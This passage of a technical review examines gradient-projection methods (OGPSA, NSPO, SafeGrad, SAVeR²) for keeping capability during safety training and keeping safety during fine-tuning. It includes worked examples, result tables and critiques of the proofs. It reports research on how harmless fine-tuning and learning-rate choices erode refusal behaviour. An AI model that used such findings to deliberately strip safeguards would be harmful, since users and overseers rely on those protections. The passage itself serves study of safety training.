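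RWKU comes closest to testing shared knowledge directly, because it includes questions about subjects closely related to the people to be forgotten. Llama 3 8B scored 85.1 on these questions before erasure and 56.9 after the best SAGO run, a much larger loss than the same method caused on MMLU. Some loss may be inevitable, since a fact such as who married whom belongs to both people and the model must forget one of them. But scores on these questions ranged from 15.5 to 56.9 depending on the method, and without a retrained model for comparison, the highest score an erased model could reach is unknown.

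None of these experiments measures how much knowledge the forget and retain sets share. For hazardous biology, a direct test would be to train the same network twice, with and without the hazardous documents, and compare the two models on general biology and on the WMDP questions. If the model trained without the documents did worse on general biology, the difference would be an upper limit on the loss that can't be avoided when they are removed. That model's WMDP score would show how much of the hazardous knowledge a model can infer from the biology it keeps.

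## Projecting out the conflicting part of a gradient

PCGrad treats the two losses alike, but a developer who adds safety training to a finished model usually wants to protect one of them. GRU projects only the forget gradient, so that erasure does less damage to retained knowledge. Other methods use one-sided projection in refusal training and in later fine-tuning. These methods differ in what they protect. When safety and ability compete, that choice largely determines which one the model loses.

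### OGPSA's update rule

Sun and colleagues protect general ability from refusal training. Their method, OGPSA (orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment), keeps the safety loss as it is and edits its gradient before each step:

1. The program computes *reference gradients* $g^{(1)},\dots,g^{(M)}$, one for each ability to protect. The main experiments use two. One comes from 200 general instructions with good answers, the other from 200 examples that contrast correct answers with made-up ones.
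2. It converts the reference gradients into perpendicular vectors of length one, $u_1, u_2, \dots$, by the Gram–Schmidt process. The first is $u_1 = g^{(1)}/\|g^{(1)}\|$. For the second, it subtracts from $g^{(2)}$ the component along $u_1$ and rescales the rest. If almost nothing is left, it drops that gradient.
3. At every training step, it removes from the safety gradient the components along all these vectors and steps along the remainder:

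$$g_{\mathrm{safe}}' = g_{\mathrm{safe}} - \sum_j \langle g_{\mathrm{safe}}, u_j\rangle\, u_j, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g_{\mathrm{safe}}'.$$

4. After $K$ steps, it recomputes the reference gradients, which change as the parameters move.

Sun and colleagues prove that OGPSA's step is the steepest safety step among those that leave every reference loss unchanged to first order. The safety gradient is the sum of $g_\parallel$, which lies in the span of the reference gradients, and $g_\perp$, which is perpendicular to that span. An allowed unit direction $v$ is perpendicular to every reference gradient, so $\langle g_{\mathrm{safe}}, v\rangle = \langle g_\perp, v\rangle$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this inner product is at least $-\|g_\perp\|$, and it reaches that value when $v = -g_\perp/\|g_\perp\|$. OGPSA keeps exactly $g_\perp$, so no allowed direction lowers the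 safety loss faster than its step.

The constraint is stricter than necessary because it prevents a reference loss from falling as well as from rising. Take reference gradients $(2,0,0)$ and $(1,1,0)$ and a safety gradient $(3,-2,1)$. The inner products are 6 and 1, so a plain safety step would lower all three losses. OGPSA still removes the first two coordinates and keeps $(0,0,1)$, so the safety loss falls at a rate of 1 instead of 14. If the safety gradient were identical to a reference gradient, training would stop. PCGrad avoids this by projecting only when the inner product is negative. *UP-MOPD* (2026), a paper on training one model from several teacher models, describes a version for many losses. It replaces the original gradient with the closest vector that has an inner product of at least zero with every protected gradient.

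### Results on Qwen and Llama

Sun and colleagues trained two chat models on 10,000 harmful prompts with refusals, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by DPO. At their batch size, this comes to about 234 steps of supervised fine-tuning and 78 of DPO. They refreshed the reference gradients every 30 steps during supervised fine-tuning and every 5 during DPO.

Each cell in the table lists the scores of the original model, the model after ordinary safety training and the model after safety training with OGPSA. The first four tests measure safety. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit, and AdvGLUE contains language tasks with misleading wording.

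| Test | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest, harmful prompts only | 65.5 / 92.5 / 90.5 | 88.5 / 87.0 / 91.5 |
| WildChat, toxic requests | 16.0 / 65.8 / 63.6 | 15.8 / 59.4 / 45.8 |
| Questions inviting stereotypes | 96.7 / 99.6 / 100.0 | 89.9 / 72.6 / 88.1 |
| StrongReject, disguised requests | 44.8 / 95.5 / 97.1 | 56.6 / 99.9 / 94.5 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 3.33 / 0.53 / 3.03 | 1.90 / 0.28 / 3.28 |
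| GPQA | 34.2 / 31.0 / 31.3 | 22.9 / 26.9 / 28.0 |
| MMLU | 73.5 / 72.1 / 70.6 | 71.1 / 69.0 / 70.0 |
| IFEval | 64.3 / 51.9 / 64.0 | 67.3 / 43.3 / 57.7 |
| HHH, choosing the better answer | 88.8 / 88.4 / 89.0 | 86.6 / 84.5 / 85.0 |
| AdvGLUE | 77.6 / 66.9 / 72.4 | 46.3 / 34.5 / 43.7 |

The headline result is an "average gain" that rises from 33.98 per cent with ordinary training to 42.74 per cent with OGPSA on Qwen, and from 19.74 to 32.98 per cent on Llama. The average is the mean of ten relative changes from the original model, so tests with low starting scores dominate it. Qwen's SimpleQA score was 3.33 per cent before training, 0.53 after ordinary training and 3.03 with OGPSA. OGPSA therefore cut the relative loss from 84 to 9 per cent, which alone accounts for about 7.5 of the 8.8 points by which the average rose. On Llama, SimpleQA adds 15.8 points to an average that rose by only 13.2,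 so the other nine tests together lowered it, mainly because of WildChat. Sun and colleagues treat the individual test scores as the main evidence.

Those scores do show a benefit, most clearly on IFEval, where OGPSA recovered almost all of the 12 points Qwen had lost and 14 of the 24 Llama had lost. On AdvGLUE, it recovered half of Qwen's loss and most of Llama's. Qwen's MMLU score, however, was lower with OGPSA than without it. Qwen's safety was about the same either way, while Llama's safety scores with OGPSA were 14 points lower on WildChat and 5 lower on StrongReject, but 16 higher on stereotypes. None of the ten tests measures over-refusal, because the XSTest score covers only the harmful prompts.

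It is unclear what the projection preserves on SimpleQA. After supervised fine-tuning alone, Qwen scored 0.79 per cent without projection. Protecting only the gradient on general instructions raised the score to 1.16, and protecting only the gradient on factual answers raised it to 3.70. Protecting a gradient from 200 school mathematics problems raised it to 3.44, although these problems contain almost none of the facts that SimpleQA tests. The projection may be preserving something more general than factual knowledge, such as the model's tendency to give a definite answer.

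Plain supervised fine-tuning took 1 hour 49 minutes, and OGPSA took 2 hours 56 minutes. Mixing 10,000 general examples into the safety data took 4 hours 5 minutes. OGPSA processed only 11 per cent more text than plain fine-tuning but took 61 per cent longer, so handling the gradients probably accounted for much of the extra time.

### NSPO's null space

A reference gradient summarises a whole data set in one direction. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect what each layer computes on general text instead. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$, and let the columns of $K$ be the inputs it receives while the original model reads that text. An update $\Delta$ with $\Delta K = 0$ leaves the outputs as they were:

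$$(W + \Delta)K = WK.$$

Such updates lie in the *null space* of $K$. The method, called NSPO, finds this space by computing the eigenvectors of $KK^\top$ and keeping those with eigenvalues close to zero, which are the directions in which the layer's inputs have almost no component. It then multiplies the safety gradient for $W$ by $\hat U\hat U^\top$ before each step, where the columns of $\hat U$ are the eigenvectors it kept. NSPO does this during reinforcement learning, with a safety classifier supplying the reward.

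If the condition holds exactly in every layer, the model's predictions on the protected text stay fixed for steps of any size. The first layer's outputs on that text do not change, so the second layer receives the same inputs as before, and so on through the network. The program therefore never has to recompute $K$. This guarantee is much stronger than OGPSA's, which fixes only the average loss on each reference set, and only to first order.

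An exact null space rarely exists, though. A thousand texts contain far more tokens than a layer has input dimensions, so the inputs usually span all of them and only $\Delta = 0$ satisfies the condition. Niu and colleagues therefore keep every eigenvector with an eigenvalue below 0.0005, which makes the protection approximate. Lowering this cut-off preserved ability better but reduced safety, and raising it did the opposite, much as changing a loss weight would. Protecting more text also improved ability and reduced safety, because it left fewer directions free.

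The table shows results before and after NSPO for the two models that Niu and colleagues trained. The first three rows give the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Test | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 7.5 → 0.2 | 13.8 → 0.5 |
| SORRY-Bench | 34.2 → 16.8 | 41.9 → 19.5 |
| ALERT | 3.8 → 1.0 | 8.6 → 0.8 |
| MMLU | 63.8 → 63.6 | 71.7 → 71.7 |
| AlpacaEval, general instructions | 96.2 → 93.2 | 94.4 → 94.3 |
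| GSM8K | 75.4 → 76.4 | 81.7 → 82.0 |
| OlympiadBench, hard mathematics | 5.7 → 5.0 | 37.8 → 39.0 |

Apart from a three-point fall on AlpacaEval for Llama, the loss of capability is close to zero. This is partly to be expected on GSM8K, since the protected mathematics problems came from that dataset, but MMLU and OlympiadBench scores also showed little or no loss. None of the fourteen main benchmarks measures over-refusal.

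Niu and colleagues also removed the KL penalty, arguing that it pulls the model back towards unsafe behaviour. In their comparison, reinforcement learning with neither the penalty nor the projection made the models safe but damaged their abilities. Adding the KL penalty protected those abilities but lost much of the safety, while NSPO kept most of both. Training steps with the projection were 5 to 8 per cent slower than steps with no safeguard, and about a fifth faster than steps with the KL penalty.

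### Choosing what to protect

OGPSA and NSPO restrict the safety update to protect general ability. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models worries instead about losing safety, because a customer's data may contain harmful examples. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore projects the customer's gradient. When that gradient conflicts with the safety gradient, SafeGrad applies PCGrad's projection to it and then adds the whole safety gradient, multiplied by a fixed weight (1 by default). The safety loss is a KL penalty that keeps the model's answers to 100 harmful prompts close to those of the original safe model.

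The conflict in Yi and colleagues' experiments came from the harmful examples. The cosine between the two gradients was 0.02 when the customer's data contained no harmful examples. It fell steadily as the harmful share grew, reaching −0.05 when a quarter of the examples were harmful and −0.16 when all were. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B to classify the sentiment of film reviews, with a quarter of the 1,000 examples harmful. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered 53.8 per cent of harmful test prompts unsafely. Mixing in the 100 safety examples reduced this to 37.5 per cent, and SafeGrad reduced it to 4.2 per cent. Accuracy on the reviews was 94.0 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning and 93.9 per cent with SafeGrad. SafeGrad uses a different safety loss from simple mixing as well as adding the projection, so the comparison does not show how much the projection contributed. At a cosine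 of −0.05, projection removes a component only a twentieth as long as the customer's gradient.

SafeGrad lowers the safety loss even when doing so raises the user's loss. With $g_{\mathrm{user}} = (1,2)$ and $g_{\mathrm{safe}} = (1,-3)$, the projected user gradient is $(1.5, 0.5)$, and adding the safety gradient gives $(2.5, -2.5)$. The inner product of this update with the safety gradient is 10, so the safety loss falls. Its inner product with the original user gradient is −2.5, so the user's loss rises, even though the projection removed the conflicting part of the user gradient.

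Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, reverse the roles again for reasoning models, which they train on safety and reasoning problems together using reinforcement learning. When the two gradients conflict, they project the safety gradient to the closest vector that does not oppose the reasoning gradient, then add the whole reasoning gradient. To lose less of the safety gradient, they build the reasoning gradient from the examples that conflict least with the safety gradient. This weakens the protection where it matters most, because it leaves out the reasoning problems that safety training would damage most.

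Conflict can also arise within safety training. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) considers training a model to refuse fewer harmless prompts. The method removes the part of the training gradient that lies in a subspace associated with refusal, so that the model keeps refusing harmful requests. In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) pick one of the two gradients at random at each conflicting step and project out the part that conflicts with the other, to avoid favouring either.

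The earlier two-parameter example with a real trade-off shows how much the choice matters. The losses were $L_{\mathrm{LM}} = \tfrac12 x^2$ and $L_{\mathrm{safe}} = \tfrac12(x-1)^2$, and every $x$ between 0 and 1 was Pareto optimal. The table shows the result of plain gradient descent from $x = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.1 and equal weights.

| Rule at a conflicting step | Final $x$ | $L_{\mathrm{LM}}$ | $L_{\mathrm{safe}}$ |
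|---|---|---|---|
| Project the safety gradient and use nothing else (OGPSA) | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.405 |
| Project the safety gradient, add the language modelling gradient (SAVeR²) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Project the language modelling gradient, add the safety gradient (SafeGrad) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Project one at random, add the other (NeuronGuard) | around 0.5 | about 0.13 | about 0.13 |

The gradients point in exactly opposite directions here, so projection removes one of them completely, and the protected loss is reduced nearly as much as possible. Random projection has the same effect on average as an equally weighted sum with half the learning rate. A fixed loss weight would let the developer choose any trade-off between the two losses, whereas one-sided projection leads to one extreme or leaves the model where the conflict began. Projection therefore cannot determine how much ability to give up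 for a gain in safety. It can help only where both losses can improve, or where one can improve without harming the other.

### Where the first-order guarantee fails

OGPSA's proof has a gap at minima of the language modelling loss, where safety training often starts. The gradient of that loss is zero there, so the projection has no direction to remove and leaves the safety step unchanged. The step can still raise the loss through the curvature term of the Taylor expansion, which is proportional to $\eta^2$.

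The version of the two-parameter example without a trade-off, where $L_{\mathrm{safe}} = \tfrac12(x+y-1)^2$, starts at such a minimum. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first safety step is not projected and moves the parameters from $(0,0)$ to $(0.1, 0.1)$. From the second step on, the language modelling gradient is $(0.1, 0)$, so projection removes further movement in $x$. Training ends at $(0.1, 0.9)$ with a language modelling loss of 0.005, compared with 0.125 without projection. The loss with projection is $\eta^2/2$, so a learning rate of 0.01 would reduce it to 0.00005.

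OGPSA never repairs this initial damage, because it holds the reference loss constant instead of lowering it. A rule that adds the language modelling gradient back, as SAVeR² does, would reach $(0,1)$, where both losses are zero. Descent on the plain sum of the losses also gets there, as the earlier calculation showed, so in this case the repair comes from joint training and not from projection.

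Refreshing the reference gradients only occasionally makes the gap much wider. If the program computes them at the start and again after five steps, the first five steps are unprotected and $x$ reaches 0.34. Training then ends with a language modelling loss of 0.056, nearly half the loss without projection. A real model is rarely exactly at a minimum of its reference losses, but near one, a gradient estimated from a few hundred examples may be mostly sampling noise, in which case the projection protects an almost arbitrary direction.

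Experiments with OGPSA show the same sensitivity. During DPO on Qwen, a basis computed once at the start left the SimpleQA score at 1.50 per cent, close to the 1.57 per cent without projection. Refreshing the basis every ten steps raised the score to 2.91 per cent, and every two steps to 3.49 per cent. More frequent refreshing also improved resistance to disguised harmful requests, from 65.0 per cent at ten steps to 80.6 per cent at two, compared with 63.6 per cent without projection. This improvement does not follow from the proof, since projection can only slow the first-order fall of the safety loss.

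Sun, Liu and colleagues try to bound the damage that remains when the program projects at every step. If the slope of the reasoning objective changes at a rate of at most $L$ per unit of distance, the total loss of reasoning reward after $T$ steps is at most

$$\frac{L}{2}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\eta_t^2\,\|g_t\|^2,$$

where $g_t$ is the combined update. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps halves this bound if the gradients stay the same size. With exact gradients and very small steps, then, the protected objective cannot get noticeably worse. But nobody knows $L$ for a large model, so the bound does not give a number. It also assumes the true reasoning gradient, whereas the program uses an estimate from a small batch of selected problems.

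The measured protection was modest. On a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the average over five tests of mathematics, code and knowledge fell from 65.5 before safety training to 64.8 after SAVeR². The score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8 to 33.7, so the method did not fully preserve programming ability. The model scored 33.7 on LiveCodeBench and 93.1 on MATH500 when trained with the reasoning-preserving mechanism, compared with 32.5 and 90.6 without it. All the LiveCodeBench scores are multiples of 1/166, which suggests that the mechanism made a difference of two problems on that test. When Sun, Liu and colleagues applied the whole method to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, its MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

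Adam's rescaling can undo the guarantee as well. *UP-MOPD* proves that rescaling can make a step raise one loss even if the original step would have lowered every loss. SafeGrad passes its projected gradient to AdamW, a version of Adam, so the guarantee does not strictly hold for SafeGrad's actual steps.

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* proposes a way to measure this problem. Let $P$ project onto the refusal subspace, let $u$ be the gradient after that subspace has been removed, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of Adam's scaling factors. The *leakage* is

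$$\frac{\|P D u\|}{\|D u\|},$$

the share of the rescaled update's length that has returned to the protected subspace. It is zero if Adam scales every coordinate equally. The same measure for the unprojected gradient gives a baseline, so a developer can see how much of the projection's effect survives.

NSPO avoids the problem of a vanishing reference gradient because it protects every direction in which the layers' inputs vary, regardless of the loss's slope. This suggests that, near a minimum, protection should depend on how sensitive the model's outputs are to each parameter change.

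### Springer and colleagues on curvature

The same difficulty arises when a safe model learns a new task. If safety training has reached its optimum, the safety gradient is zero, and a projection based on that gradient has nothing to protect. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, use this starting point to explain why training on harmless data can make a model less safe. They define the loss of safety as the drop in the average log-probability of safe answers, and they assume that the original model matches the ideal distribution of those answers exactly. For a small change $\Delta\theta$, the loss of safety is then about

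$$\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta.$$

$F$ is the *Fisher matrix*, which measures how strongly small parameter changes alter the model's output distribution on the safety prompts. The argument rests on three conditions about $F$ and the gradient $g$ of the new task's loss, both at the original parameters:

- *Low-rank sensitivity*: a few eigenvectors of $F$ have large eigenvalues, and the rest add up to almost nothing. Safety therefore depends on movement in a small *sensitive subspace*. Let $P$ be the projection onto it.
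- *Initial orthogonality*: the task gradient is nearly perpendicular to that subspace, so $Pg$ is close to zero. The first training steps look harmless.
- *Curvature coupling*: with $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the task loss, $\|F^{1/2} P H g\|$ is at least some positive number $\gamma$. As training proceeds, the task gradient turns towards the sensitive subspace.

Under continuous gradient descent on the task loss, the parameters after time $t$ have moved by

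$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2} H g + O(t^3).$$

By the second condition, the first term has almost no component in the sensitive subspace. By the third condition, the next term does have a component there, so the displacement in that subspace grows at least as fast as $\gamma t^2/2$ in units scaled by $F^{1/2}$. The loss of safety is quadratic in the displacement, which gives about $\gamma^2 t^4/8$. If the task gradient had pointed into the sensitive subspace from the start, the displacement would have grown as $t$ and the loss of safety as $t^2$.

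A two-parameter example shows the mechanism. Let the safety loss be $L_{\mathrm{safe}} = \tfrac12 y^2$ and the task loss be $-x - xy$. At $(0,0)$ the task gradient is $(-1, 0)$, which is perpendicular to the sensitive direction $y$. Gradient descent on the task loss increases $x$ at the rate $1+y$ and $y$ at the rate $x$. Early in training, $x \approx t$ and $y \approx t^2/2$, so $L_{\mathrm{safe}} \approx t^4/8$ and doubling the training time multiplies the safety loss by sixteen.

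The general proof has a gap. The quadratic formula for the loss of safety omits a term of order $\|\Delta\theta\|^3$. The parameters as a whole move a distance proportional to $t$, so this error may be of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small. The lower bound can then be negative and therefore uninformative. If the remaining directions were exactly flat, the cubic term along the initial path would have to be zero, because the safety loss cannot fall below its minimum. But other terms of order $t^4$ would remain, and they could cancel the one in the theorem.

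The theorem also concerns training on the task loss alone, without projecting the updates, yet Springer and colleagues conclude that curvature makes projection fail. Removing the sensitive component from every update would keep displacement in that fixed subspace at zero, whatever the curvature of the task loss. Harm could still occur if the subspace rotated as the parameters moved. An appendix bounds that rotation, but again for unprojected training. Springer and colleagues allow that projection might work if it continually tracked the changing subspace.

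In the example, even SafeGrad's simple rule stops the drift. With a learning rate of 0.1, $y$ reaches 0.47 after ten unprotected steps. Under SafeGrad's rule, only the first two steps are unprotected, because the safety gradient is still zero, and $y$ reaches 0.01. After that the two gradients conflict, so projection removes the harmful part of the task gradient, and the safety gradient slowly brings $y$ back towards zero. The $t^4$ law is therefore an argument against checking for conflict only at the start of training, but it does not show that a projection recomputed at every step must fail.

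The experiments test parts of the argument but not the law itself. Springer and colleagues estimated the Fisher matrix for each weight matrix of two small models from 100 safe answers, after compressing the gradients to 4,096 dimensions. A few eigenvalues dominated, as the first condition requires. But a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, so part of this pattern was guaranteed. The researchers did not measure $\gamma$, which they considered too computationally demanding, or track the loss of safety over time.

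Their main test used an *overlap score*, $\Delta W^\top F\, \Delta W$, where $\Delta W$ is the change that fine-tuning made to a weight matrix, written as a vector. After full fine-tuning, data sets of bad medical and risky financial advice had high overlap scores, similar to those of openly harmful data, while ordinary data sets had lower ones. One set of 100 instructions, which earlier researchers had selected because it tended to break safety, did not fit the pattern. With LoRA, the scores did not clearly track harmfulness. Calculating the score also requires the finished weights, so developers can use it to assess a trained model before testing it, but not to predict problems before training.

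The same experiments suggest that the damage is not inevitable. A judge rated the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. The original Llama 3.2 3B scored 1.11. Full fine-tuning raised the score to 1.38 with 100 school mathematics problems and to 1.77 with dialogue summaries. With LoRA, the score was 1.10 after training on either data set.

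## Whether removing gradient conflict does better than ordinary tuning

Projection methods assume that gradient conflict causes the loss of capability or safety, and that removing the conflict therefore removes the loss. The first assumption is nearly true by definition. If training moves the parameters smoothly down the safety loss, the total change in the language modelling loss by time $T$ is

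$$L_{\mathrm{LM}}(\theta(T)) - L_{\mathrm{LM}}(\theta(0)) = -\int_0^T \langle g_{\mathrm{LM}}, g_{\mathrm{safe}}\rangle\, dt.$$

With small steps, the language modelling loss can rise only if its gradient has a negative inner product with the safety gradient for part of the run. With larger steps, curvature can also raise it. Finding conflict in a run that damaged the model is therefore little help in deciding how best to avoid the damage. A better loss weight, a lower learning rate or a low-rank update might prevent it equally well, without comparing gradients. The second assumption, that removing conflict does better than ordinary tuning, needs a test against ordinary training with carefully tuned settings.

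### Tests on translation, images and small networks

Two groups ran such tests in 2022 on networks that learn several tasks at once. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained models to translate English into two languages, pairing French with Chinese, German or Romanian. For the weighted sum, they varied the share of French examples from 10 to 90 per cent, which on average has the same effect as varying the loss weight. They also trained models with five special optimisers, including PCGrad and MGDA. They used the same batch size and number of steps for every run and tuned the learning rate for each method.

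With Chinese and German, all the special optimisers gave results on the same trade-off curve as the weighted sums. In most runs, these optimisers barely changed the weights they gave to the two languages, so they behaved much like fixed weights. The test results showed no trade-off between Romanian, which had only 610,000 training examples, and French, which had 41 million. One unequal weighting, about 30 to 70, was best for both languages. The special optimisers settled near equal weights and did worse.

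In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) tested the plain sum of the losses without tuning the weights. They added standard protections against overfitting, such as early stopping and dropout, which switches off random units during training. On two digit-recognition tasks, the confidence intervals of all the methods overlapped over ten runs. No special optimiser consistently beat the plain sum on 40 image-labelling tasks or in reinforcement learning. Kurin and colleagues suspect that special optimisers work partly by reducing overfitting. Xin and colleagues instead think that these optimisers only pick different points on the same curve, and that earlier researchers had tuned their baselines poorly.

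Poor tuning is easy to miss. Xin and colleagues simulated many small searches, each over a different set of three learning rates spaced a factor of ten apart. The best result varied six to seven times as much between searches as between random seeds. A new method can therefore look better because its search happened to include a good learning rate, and repeating the runs with new seeds will not reveal this. Special optimisers also slow training. Computing a separate gradient for each language cut training speed from 11.5 to 4.8 steps per second. For about the same time per step, Xin and colleagues could train an ordinary model with four times as many layers, which improved the whole trade-off curve.

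Neither group tested language model safety. A translation model trained on millions of sentences has time to converge to the trade-off curve, while safety training may last only a few hundred steps and starts from a model that is already capable. *AutoScale* (2025) also notes that finding good weights takes several training runs, so projection could still be useful if it made that search unnecessary.

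*Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (2024) reports that gradient conflict made several aspects of optimisation worse but did not predict how well a model generalised. In *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained networks with a few million parameters to produce coloured grids from descriptions and to answer questions about such grids. In some runs, they projected out a chosen fraction of the conflict at every step. Removing all of it changed the average accuracy on the two tasks by 0.2 percentage points, compared with a spread of 3.7 points between seeds.

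However, there was very little conflict to remove. Its average strength was 0.005, on a scale where 1 means the gradients are exactly opposed throughout the network. The experiment therefore cannot show what projection would do for strongly opposed losses, such as those in the erasure task where Xiao and colleagues measured a mean cosine of −0.40.

Jiang and colleagues also compared seven ways of combining the gradients, over 63 runs. PCGrad averaged 82.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 81.4 per cent for ordinary training. MGDA favoured the grid-drawing task, whose gradient was much shorter, and answered only 39 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 63 per cent for ordinary training. A version of the SOAP optimiser failed completely at drawing in all nine runs, yet its cosines looked normal. The final training loss tracked accuracy closely, with a rank correlation of −0.93,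 and was a better guide to performance than the cosine.

### Comparisons in language models

The best evidence that removing conflict helps a language model comes from multilingual training. Hoang and colleagues applied PCGrad, MGDA and a related method called CAGrad separately to each block of parameters in four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Average accuracy on the eight training languages was 0.8 to 1.8 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning on a balanced mixture of languages. On five languages absent from the training data, it was 0.9 to 2.7 points higher.

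The balanced mixture is only one choice of weights, and a search might have found a better one. Some of MGDA's benefit came from preserving what the model could already do. On the five absent languages, Qwen3 4B scored 71.2 before fine-tuning, 68.1 after ordinary training on the balanced mixture and 70.8 after training with MGDA. A lower learning rate might have had a similar effect.

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) compares trade-off curves for reinforcement learning with goals such as clarity and conciseness. With two reinforcement learning algorithms, adjusting the weights during training according to the gradients gave better results than fixed weights. With a third, it gave better results on two of the goals. But each result is an average over all the points on a method's curve, so it depends on where those points lie. The method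 also changes the weights rather than projecting gradients.

Two projection studies covered earlier do concern safety. Cai and colleagues found large gains from PCGrad, which raised Mistral's MMLU score from 27.8 to 51.4 when they updated only the attention heads marked as risky on their map. Their trade-off plot compares PCGrad with ordinary fine-tuning but does not vary the loss weight. Sun and colleagues compared OGPSA with mixing in general examples, but they tested only one mixing ratio, so another ratio might have matched OGPSA.

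No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared projection with a well-tuned weighted sum in safety training at equal compute. The compute and memory that projection needs only partly justify this gap. *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026) estimates that PCGrad on 136 tasks with a three-billion-parameter model would need 9,180 projections per step and 816 gigabytes just to store the gradients. But with one safety loss and one language modelling loss, there is only one pair of gradients, which would take about 12 gigabytes to store.

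### Guo and colleagues on harmless examples

If conflict causes the damage, developers might avoid it by choosing training examples whose gradients do not conflict with safety. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, using the original chat model and two copies with extra safety training. They fine-tuned each on 100 harmless instructions from the Alpaca data set and then asked it harmful questions. Before fine-tuning, the original model had answered 6.2 per cent of these questions harmfully, and the copies none.

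They ranked the instructions in two ways. The first compared each example's gradient with the gradient on openly harmful examples and counted those pointing in a similar direction as high conflict. The second came from *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025), which attributes the damage to unusual examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after fine-tuning.

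| Model before fine-tuning | Low conflict, first ranking | Low conflict, second ranking | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 52.7 | 66.7 | 76.2 |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 54.2 | 61.8 | 83.0 |
| With 10,000 extra safety examples | 54.6 | 70.6 | 63.4 |

Guo and colleagues say, without giving figures, that high-conflict examples broke refusal to a comparable degree. They conclude that conflict affects how severe the damage is but is not needed to cause it. In five of the six comparisons, low-conflict examples produced 9 to 29 points less harm than random ones.

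These results rule out the idea that a few unusual examples do all the damage and that filtering them out would keep a model safe, but they leave open the possibility of conflict between the whole update and the safety loss. The rankings use gradients calculated before fine-tuning, and the gradient of a harmless example can turn towards directions that matter for safety as training proceeds, as Springer and colleagues argue. "Low conflict" is also relative. The 100 lowest-ranked examples could still push the model slightly towards harmful answers, and the pushes would add up over 25 steps. By the integral above, the safety loss can rise under small steps only if there is conflict somewhere along the path. Testing for this conflict would mean comparing each actual update with the current safety gradient, or projecting out the conflict during training and checking whether the model still refuses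 harmful requests.

Guo and colleagues offer a different explanation, in which fine-tuning disrupts the late layers that turn recognition of a harmful request into a refusal. Copying the final layer's activation from the safe model into the damaged one restored 97 per cent of the lost preference for refusal words over compliant ones. Ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful answers back to zero. This explanation is compatible with gradient conflict, since an update that opposes the safety gradient could act mainly on those layers.

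### Learning rate and batch size

Guo and colleagues used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ for full fine-tuning, and training on 100 harmless examples also lowered the original Llama model's MMLU score by 14 points. Such a large drop from so little data suggests that the steps were too large. *Benign Samples Matter!* reports that harmfulness rose to a plateau at learning rates above this value, and suggests a lower rate as a simple remedy.

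Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on two sets of harmless instructions, Dolly and Alpaca, while varying the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches averaged before each update. When a slower setting learned less per pass, they trained for more passes. Each cell in the table gives the quality of the model's answers on a ten-point scale, followed by the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

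| Method | Dolly | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 4.46 / 16.0 | 4.98 / 18.5 |
| Tuned settings | 4.89 / 4.6 | 4.67 / 8.1 |
| Safety examples mixed in | 4.30 / 4.8 | 4.97 / 9.8 |
| A-GEM | 3.81 / 0.6 | 4.16 / 2.3 |
| Weight averaging | 4.33 / 2.7 | 5.38 / 3.1 |

On Dolly, tuning the settings improved both quality and safety, so much of the damage under the default settings could have been avoided without any safety data. The choice of instructions also mattered, since no harmful requests succeeded after training on 15,000 examples from a third set, ORCA, under the default settings.

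A-GEM is a projection method that keeps the update from having a negative inner product with the gradient on stored safety examples. Comparing it with tuned settings is the nearest available test of whether removing conflict does better than tuning. On both Alpaca and Dolly, A-GEM was the safest method but had the lowest answer quality. It therefore reached a different point on the trade-off between safety and quality, one that a weighted sum with more safety data might also have reached. Its safety advantage over tuning was larger on two other models. On Qwen2.5 3B, 2.5 per cent of harmful requests succeeded with A-GEM and 13.3 per cent with tuned settings. On Phi-3, the figures were 4.6 and 18.3 per cent. However, tuning used no safety examples, so the extra data may explain much of the gap.

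One weakness of the safety figures is that a program counted an answer as safe if it contained any phrase from a list that includes "I cannot" but also "Hello!". Another language model also rated Llama as safer after tuning. But tuning made Llama answer fewer harmless requests that looked suspicious. The share it answered fell from 80.5 to 74.8 per cent, and to 67.6 per cent with A-GEM.

Kim and colleagues explain the effect of the settings by the shape of the two losses. When they added random noise to the original model's parameters, refusal disappeared while general quality was declining only slowly. For noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every parameter, the expected loss is about

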